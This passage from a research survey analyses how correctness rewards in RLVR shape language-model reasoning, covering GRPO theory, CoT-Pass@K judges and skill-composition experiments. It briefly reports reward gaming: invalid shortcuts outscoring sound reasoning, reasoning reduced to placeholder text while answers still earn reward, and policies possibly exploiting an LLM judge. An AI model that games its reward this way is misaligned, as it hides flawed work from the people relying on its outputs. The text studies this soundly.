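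The main weakness of the study is that the first checkpoint came after 200 steps of reinforcement learning, so there was no model from before this training to compare with. If OLMo changed as quickly as the model that Du and colleagues studied, most of the internal change happened before the first measurement. Accuracy also rose only from 58.0% to 61.3% between the first and last checkpoints, which left little improvement to explain. A steady probe score does not rule out better checking either, because a model that could always detect errors, but learned to go back and fix them only during training, would keep the same score while solving more problems.

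## Correct steps rewarded through correct answers

When a response reaches the right answer, GRPO rewards any mistakes in it along with the correct steps. Over many responses, the reward can still favour sound reasoning, because sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does.

Suppose a model reasons soundly in 30% of its responses to a problem and gets 90% of those right. It gets 20% of the rest right, by guessing or through errors that cancel out. Out of 100 responses, 27 reach the right answer through sound reasoning and 14 through flawed reasoning. Sound reasoning therefore makes up 27 of the 41 rewarded responses, or about 66%, more than twice its share of all responses. If the answer is easy to guess and flawed reasoning is right half the time, 35 flawed responses are rewarded, and the sound share falls to 27 of 62, or about 44%, which is still above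 the original 30%.

### The theorem and its limits

Wen and colleagues turned this argument into a theorem about GRPO. Let $p_c$ be the chance that the policy's reasoning is correct, $\alpha$ the chance of a right answer after correct reasoning, and $\beta$ the chance of a right answer after incorrect reasoning. They assume that the group is large and contains both right and wrong answers. Their main assumption is that $\alpha > \beta$, which they call the logic prior because they expect a model to get this property from pretraining. The expected advantages of correct and incorrect reasoning then have the same form as those for an inaccurate verifier, with $\alpha$ as the true-positive rate and $\beta$ as the false-positive rate:

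$$\frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma},\qquad -\frac{p_c(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

The expected advantage is always positive for sound reasoning and always negative for flawed reasoning. They conclude that training steadily makes correct reasoning more likely. In the example, the two values are +1.00 and −0.43. When guessing the answer is easier, these shrink to +0.58 and −0.25.

Checking the answer is a noisy way of checking the reasoning, and $\alpha-\beta$ is its $J$. As with other verifiers, systematic errors are the most dangerous. Suppose one response in ten uses an invalid shortcut that gives the right answer 95% of the time, while the other flawed responses are right only 7.5% of the time. Flawed reasoning is still right 20% of the time on average, so the theorem applies. But the shortcut's expected advantage is +1.10, higher than that of sound reasoning. As the other flawed responses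 disappear, $\beta$ rises towards 95% and overtakes $\alpha$, and the share of responses with sound reasoning starts to fall.

Wen and colleagues expect $\beta$ to fall during training, but they accept that the logic prior can fail when a base model has biases or false beliefs that happen to lead to right answers. They suspect that training reinforced such flaws in R1-Zero, whose responses were hard to read and mixed languages.

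It is also unclear how common sound reasoning can become. The ideal formula for reweighting multiplies the probability of every right response by the same factor, whether or not its reasoning is sound. In the original example, sound reasoning would rise from 30% of responses to 66%, then stop because every response would be right. To exceed 66%, training has to strengthen sound reasoning in general, not just the individual responses that contain it. Testing this explanation therefore means measuring whether sound reasoning accounts for a growing share of the model's right answers.

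### Counting only answers with sound reasoning

Ordinary pass@k cannot measure that share, and with enough attempts, guessing can also raise the score. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random would be right at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Wen and colleagues therefore proposed CoT-Pass@K (CoT stands for chain of thought), which uses the same formula as pass@k but counts a response only if both its answer and its reasoning are correct. If four of eight responses have the right answer but only one of those four also has sound reasoning, pass@4 is 0.99 and CoT-Pass@4 is 0.50.

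To judge the reasoning, they had a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, check each response for errors three times. They report results for reasoning approved by at least one check, by a majority, and by all three. They also read some cases where the base model got the right answer but the judge rejected its reasoning. In one, an AIME problem about a rhombus with its corners on a hyperbola, the base model wrongly claimed that the rhombus was a square.

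DAPO-Qwen-32B is a version of Qwen2.5-32B trained with correctness rewards on about 17,000 mathematics problems. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with it given enough attempts. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every $K$ up to 1,024. The gap was larger on the 2025 exam, whose problems were too recent to be in the base model's training data. The two models differed little on MATH-500 and another fairly easy set, and training brought no improvement on a set with many physics problems. A model that had already learned mathematics from a stronger model's worked solutions also showed no clear gain at large $K$. The positive result therefore comes from one pair of models and two exams of thirty problems each.

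Wen and colleagues then repeated the DAPO training to see when the change happened. The share of right answers whose reasoning the judge approved rose from early in training onwards. After 400 training steps, the model answered most of the training problems correctly almost every time, but for the median problem the judge still rejected the reasoning behind about 30% of the right answers. Because nearly every answer to those problems was already right, more training on them could do little to remove the remaining flaws.

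In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and used Qwen3-32B to find right answers with flawed reasoning. Accuracy rose steadily, but the flawed share of right answers stayed at around 30%. Reweighting of individual responses predicts a constant share, while Wen and colleagues found a rising share of right answers with sound reasoning, which fits the idea that training rewards sound steps. The two groups used different models and judges, so their results could differ because training affected the models differently or because the groups measured flawed reasoning differently.

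In a further trial, Ding and colleagues penalized right answers with flawed reasoning as heavily as wrong answers. Scores on the 2024 AIME rose more slowly at first but ended clearly higher. Flawed right answers thus seem to help early in training, when the model has few fully sound solutions to learn from, and to do harm later. Their method instead gives sound right answers a reward of 1, flawed right answers 0 and wrong answers −1. A flawed right answer then scores above the group's average when wrong answers outnumber sound ones and below it when sound ones outnumber wrong ones, so the method automatically shifts from encouraging flawed right answers to discouraging them.

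One of Wen and colleagues' tests depends less on a judge. They fine-tuned fresh copies of the base model on responses from different stages of DAPO training. Responses from later stages produced better copies, and a copy fine-tuned on the final model's responses reached about the same pass@1 as the final model. Even responses in which the judge had found errors became better training data as DAPO training went on. The responses had therefore improved in some way that helps on new problems, but useful habits, such as checking, could explain this as well as an increase in valid steps could.

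### How much depends on the judge

CoT-Pass@K depends on the judge noticing flawed reasoning. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested whether judges do by planting errors in 720 correct solutions that two small Qwen3.5 models had written to problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese. They used the original judge and two larger ones, with nearly the same instructions and the majority standard. The table gives the share of solutions each judge approved.

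| Version of the solution | Original judge | Qwen3.6 | DeepSeek V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 90% | 98% | 93% |
| One number changed in the middle | 92% | 98% | 93% |
| Only the final answer changed | 71% | 34% | 18% |
| The answer changed everywhere it appears | 62% | 54% | 25% |

Changing a number in the working had no measurable effect on any judge, and deleting the last quarter of the reasoning caused a drop of only 3 to 8 points. The two larger judges reacted mainly to a mismatch between the reasoning and the answer. They approved a wrong answer more often when the same wrong value appeared throughout the reasoning, even though that solution contained more errors.

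Judges may be more likely to approve solutions with these planted errors than solutions with natural ones. If the later steps still use the correct number, the changed one looks like a typo, and Taşaltı and colleagues did not check by hand how each change affected the steps after it. The judges did reject many unedited solutions. Qwen3.6 approved 62% of the right answers from older Qwen2.5 models and 95% of those from newer models. The difference between pass@64 and CoT-Pass@64 averaged 19.7 points for the older models and 4.1 for the newer ones. Taşaltı and colleagues conclude that CoT-Pass@k now adds little to ordinary pass@k. Newer models may also reason better, which would shrink the difference even with a perfect judge.

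In a comparison of a base model and its trained version, the judge's errors matter most if they favour one of the two. A judge that scores complete-looking solutions higher would raise the trained model's score if training made its solutions look more complete, whether or not the logic improved. Wen and colleagues mostly checked by hand the right answers that the judge had rejected, so their checks can't show how many flawed solutions it accepted.

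Judges can also be too strict. Ding and colleagues found that many models flagged trivial matters such as an unsimplified fraction. *C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) tested three leading models on detecting a faulty step, locating it and noticing missing steps, and no model was best at all three tasks.

In programming, a computer can check the steps, so no judge is needed. In *StepCodeReasoner* (2026), models predict both a program's output and the values it computes along the way. A model rewarded only for the final answer predicted 85.6% of outputs correctly but only 63.5% of the intermediate values, so right answers can come with many wrong steps. When training also rewarded the intermediate values, the figures were 91.6% and 80.7%. This comparison is between two trained models, so it doesn't establish whether the reward for final answers had made the steps better or worse than before.

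### When a single step gets credit

The theorem treats a chain of thought as a single unit, but a model chooses its steps one at a time. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, worked out what happens to each choice. In their simplified model, the policy can already carry out every operation it needs and only has to learn which one to use at each step. They define the task-advantage ratio of an operation at a given step as

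$$\rho=\frac{P(\text{success}\mid\text{the policy chooses the operation})}{P(\text{success}\mid\text{it chooses another})}$$

On average, an update changes the operation's score in proportion to $1-1/\rho$. Training therefore strengthens the operation if $\rho$ is above 1 and weakens it if $\rho$ is below 1, whether or not the operation is correct. If the choice between sound and flawed reasoning in the opening example were a single step, $\rho$ would be $0.9/0.2=4.5$, or 1.8 in the version with easier guessing.

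They also give a small example in which training suppresses the correct steps. The prompt is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the policy must add two more digits. The verifier always accepts 1, 1. It accepts 2, 2 only if the prompt was 1, and it never accepts a mixed pair. Suppose the policy writes 1 with probability $p$ at each step, regardless of what came before. A 1 leads to success with probability $p$, because the other digit must also be 1. A 2 leads to success with probability $(1-p)/2$. The ratio for writing 1 is therefore

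$$\rho=\frac{2p}{1-p}$$

which is above 1 only if $p$ is above one third. A policy that starts above this threshold learns to be right every time. One that starts below it settles on 2, 2 and is right half the time.

This example is also a problem for Wen and colleagues' theorem. At $p=0.25$, the policy writes the correct pair in about 6% of responses, which always succeed, while its other responses succeed 30% of the time. The logic prior holds comfortably, so by the theorem the correct pair should become more common. But only 18% of the digits in the rewarded responses are 1s, down from 25% in the policy's responses overall, so training makes 1s, and therefore the correct pair, rarer. The theorem fails here because it assumes that an update can directly raise the probability of a whole chain of reasoning, while this policy can only adjust each digit separately. In a real language model,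 the second digit's probability depends on the first, so the model could learn to follow a 1 with another 1, which makes the trap easier to escape.

Barzilai and colleagues show that when the correct operation has a clear advantage at every step, the number of updates needed grows only with the square of the number of steps. This holds, for instance, if each wrong step halves the chance of success, because a correct step then makes success at least twice as likely as a wrong one, however long the solution is.

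The opposite extreme is multiplying together a hidden selection of numbers from a list in which every number is +1 or −1. Any wrong selection still gives the right product half the time, and a correct choice helps only if all the other choices are correct too. With a list of 20 numbers and a policy that starts by choosing at random, the correct operation's ratio exceeds 1 by only about 0.000002. Barzilai and colleagues think ordinary reasoning problems are rarely like this, because in most of them a partly correct solution is more likely to succeed than a wholly wrong one.

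### How easier problems make harder ones learnable

Even with a clear advantage at every step, a long problem may produce too few successes to learn from. If each step has the same chance of being right and no mistake is recoverable, the chance of success falls quickly with length:

| Chance that each step is right | 5 steps | 15 steps | 45 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.003% | practically 0 |
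| 90% | 59% | 21% | 0.9% |
| 99% | 95% | 86% | 64% |

A model that gets each step right 90% of the time learns almost nothing from 45-step problems, but it can learn a lot from 5-step ones. If this practice makes its steps 99% reliable, it will solve most 45-step problems too. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) calls this an implicit curriculum, because the model progresses from easy problems to hard ones although the training mixes them at random.

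Their analysis uses a one-layer transformer that can already carry out each step but must learn which instruction to follow next. For problems with $L$ steps, the size of the update is roughly proportional to

$$\Delta^L(1-\Delta)$$

where $\Delta$ is close to the chance that a step is right. The first factor keeps long problems from contributing until the steps are reliable. The second makes short problems contribute less and less as the model masters them. If the next length up is only a few times longer, it starts to contribute before the shorter problems stop, and progress is smooth. If it is much longer, learning almost halts for a long time and then jumps.

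Huang and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO to multiply whole numbers. The model passed 90% accuracy within 100 steps when trained only on pairs of three-digit or four-digit numbers, but scored zero for all 1,000 steps when trained only on five-digit numbers. When they mixed every length from three to nine digits, the model learned to solve one length after another and made some progress even on the longest. When they mixed only three, six and nine digits, progress stalled between lengths and accuracy on the longest stayed at zero.

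These results explain how a reward for the final answer can teach a long series of steps, but only for problems that differ in length alone. Harder problems often need rarer knowledge or a different plan, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. Their theory also assumes that a wrong path almost never ends at the right answer. This assumption is reasonable for multiplying large numbers, whose products are hard to guess, but it leaves out cases where faulty reasoning reaches the right answer by luck, which weaken the link between right answers and sound reasoning.

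### Reasoning that the answer does not need

A reward for right answers can improve the written reasoning only if the answer depends on it. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, developed two measures to test this. For causal importance of reasoning (CIR), they cut the reasoning off after each token and make the model answer at once:

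$$\text{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\text{JS}(p_k,\,p_T)$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability of the model's final answer after the first $k$ of its $T$ reasoning tokens, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probabilities differ. A CIR of 0 means the model had settled on its answer before it wrote any reasoning. To measure sufficiency of reasoning (SR), they delete the answer from the reasoning and ask another model, GPT-4o-mini, to work out the answer, once with the question and once without. SR is the share of cases in which the two results agree. Neither measure checks whether the steps are valid.

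They trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 and a small Llama model on 40 kinds of puzzle and exercise. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR on 17. Both measures reliably improved only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. In an extreme case, a model's entire reasoning for a number puzzle shrank to "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from its instructions.

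On many of these tasks, the model did not need to write out its reasoning. Yu and colleagues trained other models to answer immediately. On tasks where both measures had ended up low, these models finished about 5 points ahead of the models that reasoned first, on average, but they were 18 points behind on the other tasks. In the theorem, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are nearly equal when the answer doesn't depend on the reasoning, so sound reasoning gets almost no extra reward. The results therefore limit where the theorem applies without contradicting it. On the hardest problems in the MATH set, where reasoning matters more, CIR rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42 while accuracy rose from 11% to 56%.

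Yu and colleagues propose two remedies. The first is to fine-tune the model on a few worked solutions from a stronger model before reinforcement learning. On eight tasks with very low scores, 64 such solutions raised the final CIR from about 0.05 to 0.4 and SR from below 0.1 to about 0.65, and larger sets generally raised accuracy as well. The second is to add CIR or SR to the correctness reward, which raised both measures and left accuracy about the same. The gain in SR remained when they removed restatements of the question from the reasoning, so the model had not simply learned to copy the question. But using SR as a reward again relies on a language model as judge, which a policy may learn to exploit.

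## New skills built from old ones

According to the fifth explanation, RLVR can teach a model new abilities, mainly by combining skills it already had. Someone who knows the multiplication table and can add may still be unable to multiply 347 by 86. The steps of long multiplication use only those two skills, but the person must also know when to use each one and where to put the results, and most people would call long multiplication a skill in its own right.

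Ordinary mathematics problems make it hard to test whether RLVR teaches procedures of this kind, because nobody knows exactly what the base model's pretraining data contained. A model that solves an unusual geometry problem may have combined two theorems for the first time, or its pretraining data may have included a web page with a similar solution. Researchers therefore invent tasks with made-up basic skills, teach the model those skills before reinforcement learning, and record which combinations appear in its training. However, these tasks are much tidier than real mathematics, where the separate skills are seldom obvious.

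### Nested string functions

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) made up 25 functions that each change a string of letters, for example by dropping repeated letters or putting brackets around every letter. The functions had meaningless names such as func_16, so the model could not guess what a function did from its name.

Training had two stages. In the first, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was given the code of each function and predicted its output. The researchers kept the correct predictions, deleted the code from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the result, so it had to memorise what each function does. The second stage used GRPO on problems with two nested functions, such as func_2(func_16(x)). The prompt named the functions without showing their code, and the reward was 1 if the final string was right. This stage used only some of the functions and the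 tests used the rest, so remembering particular pairs was no help.

A Level 3 problem has three nested functions, a Level 4 problem has four, and so on.

| Second stage | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO on single functions | below 25% | near 0 |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers to Level 2 problems | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| GRPO on Level 2 problems | 64% | 27% |

The model trained on single functions got about 90% of Level 1 problems right, so not knowing the functions doesn't explain its failures at the deeper levels. GRPO on nested functions also raised Level 4 accuracy from 1% to about 15%, although the model had never practised on more than two functions at once.

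The model's errors also changed. Yuan and colleagues had another language model sort the responses to Level 3 problems. Before training on nested functions, more than half of the responses ignored the nesting, for instance by working out only one function, and more than a third misread it. After training, the model had learned to work through the functions in order. No response ignored the nesting, and the most common error was a mistake in one of the functions.

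The model chained three functions correctly only 27% of the time. If it got each function right 90% of the time and chaining added no further difficulty, it would succeed 73% of the time. Part of the gap may arise because the strings can become longer and stranger as each function changes the previous one's output.

The improvement carried over to Countdown, the arithmetic game that Gandhi and colleagues used. Yuan and colleagues first taught a model the basics of both tasks, then used reinforcement learning only on strings. Accuracy on three-number Countdown problems was about 17% without the string training, 20% after training on single functions, and 35% after training that included nested functions. A model that had never learned the basics of Countdown failed completely. The skill that carried over must therefore have been general, perhaps the habit of finishing one step and using its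 result in the next. The result looks rather like selection, since a habit that works on both strings and arithmetic may well have come from pretraining.

The supervised control is weaker evidence than it looks in the table. Fine-tuning on correct answers to the same problems did so badly that Yuan and colleagues conclude reinforcement learning is essential. But their fine-tuning ran for only six rounds, and Xiong and colleagues found that imitating correct answers nearly matches GRPO when the answers always come from the current policy. Some of the gap between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning could therefore come from training on answers sampled from earlier versions of the policy.

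### Experiments in which composition did not appear

*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) reached a different conclusion with a different made-up task. The task uses arithmetic on the whole numbers from 0 to 10, where totals wrap round at 11, so 7 + 10 is 6. Symbols stand for the numbers and are randomly reassigned for each problem. In some problems the model applies a list of operations to a known number, and in others it has to find the number that the operations started from. A composed problem chains several of these, so that the answer to one part becomes a number in the next.

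Krishnamurthy and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on worked solutions. Both copies were trained on single problems with two to five operations, and one was also trained on chains of two very short problems. The researchers then used GRPO to train both models on chains of three to five parts. The model whose fine-tuning included two-part chains improved substantially, while the other did not improve at all, although it could solve each part. They conclude that reinforcement learning can extend composition to longer chains but does not teach it from scratch, and they point out the tension with the string experiment.

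*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (Ma and Anand, 2026) reports a similar failure. The models are given pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change, and must write a program that makes the change, using operations from a set of 119 basic ones. When the fine-tuning examples all used one operation, GRPO produced no working two-operation programs. With 250 two-operation examples, the model solved 33.6% of two-operation problems within 64 attempts after fine-tuning alone.

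The examples had to require two operations, though. Flipping a grid left to right and then top to bottom doesn't, because a single half turn gives the same result. An 8-billion-parameter model learned almost nothing from examples with a shortcut like this (0.6%, against 18.3% for examples without one). After fine-tuning on examples without shortcuts, GRPO added 2.1 points at 64 attempts and nothing at 256 or more, and success on programs with three or four operations stayed flat.

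### Why the results differ

The string and arithmetic experiments differ in several ways that could matter:

| | Yuan and colleagues | Krishnamurthy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama, 8 billion parameters | Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters |
| Skills taught first | Single functions | Problems with 2–5 operations |
| Problems in reinforcement learning | 2 nested functions | Chains of 3–5 parts |
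| Chance of guessing the answer | Practically none | 1 in 11 |
| Composition without earlier composed examples | Improved | Did not improve |

The length of the training problems may be the most important difference, because long problems produce few successes to learn from. A model that passes a result correctly from one part to the next 10% of the time, and makes no other mistakes, solves 10% of two-part problems but only 0.01% of five-part ones. The Llama model could already solve many two-function problems given enough attempts, so GRPO had successes to reward. The Qwen model without composed examples began with chains of at least three parts, so GRPO may have had almost no successes to reward.

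Guessing could have made this worse. With eleven possible answers, a random guess is right 9% of the time, and a group of eight has a 53% chance of including at least one right answer. The Qwen model may therefore have received many rewards that had nothing to do with composition. Krishnamurthy and colleagues did not test this, but in their other experiments, models that lacked a suitable method scored about 11% both before and after reinforcement learning, little better than guessing.

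The models may also have differed in how much composition they had already seen. Llama's pretraining data certainly contained a great deal of computer code, which is full of nested functions, so the model had seen the notation for combining functions even though the functions in the experiment were new to it. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) objects to the string experiment on these grounds, arguing that in a large pretrained model, learning to compose is hard to distinguish from strengthening patterns of composition that the model already had. If this is right, the two experiments are consistent, because both models needed some earlier experience of composition and Llama got it from pretraining.

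Kong, Liu and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026). They used nearly the same string functions, but their worked examples already contained three-function problems. Starting from one fine-tuned model, they ran 300 steps of reinforcement learning on either single functions or three-function problems, then tested both versions on new four-function problems. Accuracy was 4.8% before reinforcement learning, 14.8% after training on single functions and 42.6% after training on three-function problems. So even a model that has seen composed examples gains much more when the reinforcement learning includes composed problems.

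They also removed a third of the functions from the reinforcement learning problems. Performance on deeper problems largely recovered when these functions were put back inside combinations, but improved little when they were put back on their own. The best results came when the combinations in reinforcement learning did not overlap with those in the worked examples. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) similarly reports that training on composed tasks also improves the individual skills, but training on individual skills does not reliably improve composition.

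### How much pretraining has to supply

To settle how much earlier experience a model needs, researchers must also control its pretraining. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) did this with small models of 100 million parameters in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They generated word problems from diagrams showing how quantities depend on one another, which let them set the number of arithmetic operations and check every step of a solution automatically. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was also correct, which removes most of the doubt about whether a model got the answer by luck.

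The base model first learned from 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. GRPO then trained copies of it on different ranges of difficulty. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, GRPO raised pass@1 but not pass@128, whichever range it trained on. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 by up to 42 points, both on problems of that length and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. Training on problems with 17 to 20 operations helped much less, because the model solved them too rarely.

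Zhang, Neubig and Yue call the productive range the model's "edge of competence", meaning problems it usually fails but can solve given many attempts. This would explain why researchers who train on familiar mathematics often find no new abilities, while those who use unfamiliar tasks of the right difficulty do. Arithmetic experiments by Krishnamurthy and colleagues also fit this explanation. One of their models could solve 38.9% of the longer problems of the type that suited its method. Training on these problems raised this to 96.0%, while more training on short problems lowered it to 25.6%.

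In another experiment, Zhang, Neubig and Yue varied the subject matter. The same calculation can concern animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. They pretrained models on one setting with problems of every length, and on a second setting with only two-operation problems, in varying amounts. Reinforcement learning then used both settings equally, at all lengths. If the second setting made up 0.1% of the pretraining data or less, the model did not learn to solve its problems, even though half of the reinforcement learning was about them. At 1%, it learned to solve problems with as many as 20 operations. (A share of 1% sounds tiny, but comes to about 100 million tokens here.)

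They also tested mid-training, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning in which the model keeps predicting the next token but on a narrower set of data. When total computing power was fixed, using 20% for reinforcement learning and the rest for mid-training gave the best pass@1 on problems with 11 to 14 operations. For the longest problems, using 80% for reinforcement learning worked better. Combining the two stages beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 points on these longest problems, so rewards extend a skill better after some direct teaching.

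### Shortcuts in a known grammar

Abdulsalam and colleagues went further and tracked each step that a model invented. They made up a grammar with 20 symbols and rules for rewriting them. One rule might allow *ae* to become *c*, and another might allow *bc* to become *a*. They pretrained a small language model from scratch on random sequences of these rewrites, applied one rule at a time and in both directions. They then used reinforcement learning to train it to reduce long words to a single symbol. The reward was 1 if the steps had the right format and ended with the right symbol, even if some rewrites were invalid.

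The model's response was limited to 256 tokens, which is too few to write out one rule at a time on the harder problems, so the model could solve those only by combining rules. For example, it might replace *bae* with *a* in one step, which gives the same result as applying the two rules above in turn. The researchers had the complete grammar, so they could identify every valid shortcut of this kind, and they knew that pretraining had never demonstrated one.

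During the first few thousand iterations, the model mainly got better at applying single rules. Shortcuts began to spread after about 5,000 iterations and outnumbered single rules by about iteration 12,500. By the end, the model had already used most of its shortcuts at earlier checkpoints, so it had built up a stock of reusable moves. The pretrained model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups when given 1,024 attempts, while the trained model solved problems in these groups within 16 attempts.

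Imitating correct answers again did worse, and this time the reason is clearer, because the answers came from the current policy. Both methods tried out many steps that were not in the rules. With imitation, most of these steps remained invalid, while GRPO increasingly favoured the valid ones. A short calculation shows how it can do this. Suppose $n$ of the $G$ responses in a group are right, and a certain step appears in $k^+$ of the right responses and $k^-$ of the wrong ones. The advantages of all the responses that contain the step add up to

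$$\frac{k^+(1-\frac{n}{G})-k^-\frac{n}{G}}{\sigma}=\frac{n(G-n)}{G\,\sigma}\left(\frac{k^+}{n}-\frac{k^-}{G-n}\right)$$

The sign depends only on the bracket, which is the step's frequency among right responses minus its frequency among wrong ones. If an invalid step appears in one of two right responses and four of six wrong ones, the bracket is $0.50-0.67=-0.17$, and GRPO makes the step rarer. Imitation uses only the right responses, half of which contain the invalid step, so the model learns to copy it.

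To develop shortcuts, the model needed pretraining that included several word-shortening rewrites in a row. The total number of these rewrites mattered less. When they were rare in pretraining, the model never reliably developed shortcuts. It also hardly developed any in a control run where these rewrites were as common as in a successful run but fewer of them were consecutive.

This is compatible with the word-problem experiment. The second setting there needed only isolated two-operation examples, but the models had already learned to solve long problems in the first setting. In both experiments, the model needed exposure to long chains of steps somewhere, but only a little experience of the particular material. The Countdown result has the same pattern, with basic arithmetic coming from one source and practice in chaining steps from another.

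A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gave similar results when simplifying logic circuits. Fine-tuning taught it to remove one gate at a time. It then solved 39 of 40 problems for which this method fits within the length limit, but rarely solved longer ones even with 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 problems within 16 attempts in four increasingly difficult groups of 40, and every solution contained a valid shortcut. On 7 of 9 circuits, it also correctly used a shortcut that it had never needed in training. However, Qwen3 probably knew some logic from pretraining, even though the gates had unfamiliar names, so the grammar is the cleaner test.

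### Transfer to harder cases

Learned skills usually carry over to somewhat harder problems but help less as the difficulty increases further. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained another small Qwen3 model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. The training problems covered six complications one at a time, such as a rotating container, gravity or several balls. Before training, the model rarely solved any problem outside the basic set.

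| Test problems | Solved after training |
|---|---|
| As difficult as the training problems | 70–85% |
| One grade harder | 50–75% |
| Two grades harder | 15–50% |
| Three grades harder | below 10% |
| New combinations of complications | 60–70% |
| Motion that calls for a new kind of solution | near 0 |

A skill can also fade because the model stops using it. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the code of a string function and an output, and asked for two different inputs that would produce it. The model could work backwards through the function or try one input after another. Working backwards is far more efficient because, with a five-digit input, working out one digit cuts the candidates from 100,000 to 10,000, while a failed guess eliminates just one.

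After reinforcement learning, the model got about 90% of such problems right with functions it had not seen before, and it worked backwards in 85% of its responses. When the problems asked for more answers, accuracy stayed above 80%. The model used this method less reliably on three harder sets, with longer strings or functions that change a string's length, where it worked backwards less than half the time. It often listed guesses until it ran out of space, and it got only 6% of the problems with length-changing functions right.

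The model improved on the harder tests without training on problems more like them. Pang and Wang replaced half of the training problems with ones that have only one answer, which are less like the tests and no harder overall. The model then worked backwards almost twice as often on the harder tests, and its accuracy on them rose considerably, while its results on ordinary problems hardly changed. When there is only one answer, each deduction is more certain, so the training presumably rewarded deduction more consistently.

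### Transfer to new combinations

Evidence on new combinations is mixed even when the training problems are alike. The bouncing-ball model learned each complication separately, yet it solved most problems that combined two of them. On *OMEGA* (2025), an earlier set of mathematics tests, training often raised accuracy on isolated skills above 69%, but in almost all cases the model still failed when a problem required two of them together. Sun and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the tasks. A programmer can combine a rotating box with gravity by putting two pieces of code side by side, whereas combining two mathematical techniques often requires a new plan.

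Training on composed problems also helps with ordinary mathematics. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined problems in pairs, so that the answer to one became a number in the next, and tested the models on chains of three. A 4-billion-parameter model solved 69.4% of the chains after this training, compared with 40.3% after reinforcement learning on separate problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78.4% and 58.5%. Both models could already solve many chains without this training, so the result is better evidence that training improves composition than that it creates a new skill.

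A longer chain is also a limited kind of new combination, because the model may only have to repeat the same procedure more times. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, distinguished repetition from new combinations by sorting Countdown solutions by the structure of the expression. In $(a+b)\times(c-d)$, the work divides evenly into two halves, while $a-(b\times(c-d))$ has one calculation inside another. Reinforcement learning enabled the model to use structures absent from its training, which repetition alone would not explain. The model learned shallow, evenly divided expressions first. Expressions with most of the work on the right remained difficult, even compared with others of the same depth, possibly because a model writing from left to right has to commit to the first number before working out the rest.

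### Transfer to new kinds of solution

Correctness rewards have helped least when a problem requires an approach the model has never used. In the bouncing-ball tests, accuracy stayed near zero on cases with special starting conditions, such as a ball that repeats the same path forever. In *OMEGA*, accuracy also stayed near zero in most settings where problems required a new strategy.

The arithmetic experiments of Krishnamurthy and colleagues show such a failure. The easiest way to find an unknown starting number is to begin with the result and undo each operation. A model that had learned only to work forwards scored 10.7% on long problems of this type before reinforcement learning and 11.0% afterwards. It never learned to undo operations in these runs, although the idea is simple. A model that had learned both methods, but chose between them at random, rose from 27.1% to 94.1%. Most of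 that rise came from learning which method suits which problem, as the selection explanation predicts.

Sun and colleagues trained a model to learn a method that had seemed out of reach. They turned Manufactoria, an old computer game about sorting robots by their coloured tape, into a new programming language. On one family of puzzles, the model failed every test problem in 128 attempts each. GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward made no progress because there were no successes to reward. They then gave partial credit for each test that a program passed, but this soon stopped helping too. After they switched back to the right-or-wrong reward, the model solved less than 1% of the puzzles for about 450 steps, then quickly rose to nearly 100%.

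The partial credit evidently moved the model to a point where complete solutions were rare but possible. With 768 responses per step, a success rate of 0.1% would produce at least one correct response to reward in about half of the steps. The method failed on a harder family of puzzles, where the model never produced a complete solution. Practice on other puzzles could replace the partial credit, but only if they resembled the target. Puzzles about recognising patterns helped, while equally difficult ones about comparing numbers did not.

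### What counts as a new ability

Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a new skill. Yuan and colleagues define one as a strategy that solves previously unsolvable problems by combining existing abilities, and they count longer combinations as new. Krishnamurthy and colleagues classify longer chains as the improvement of an existing strategy. When training worked, the Llama model and the models Krishnamurthy and colleagues studied changed in much the same way, moving from short combinations to longer ones.

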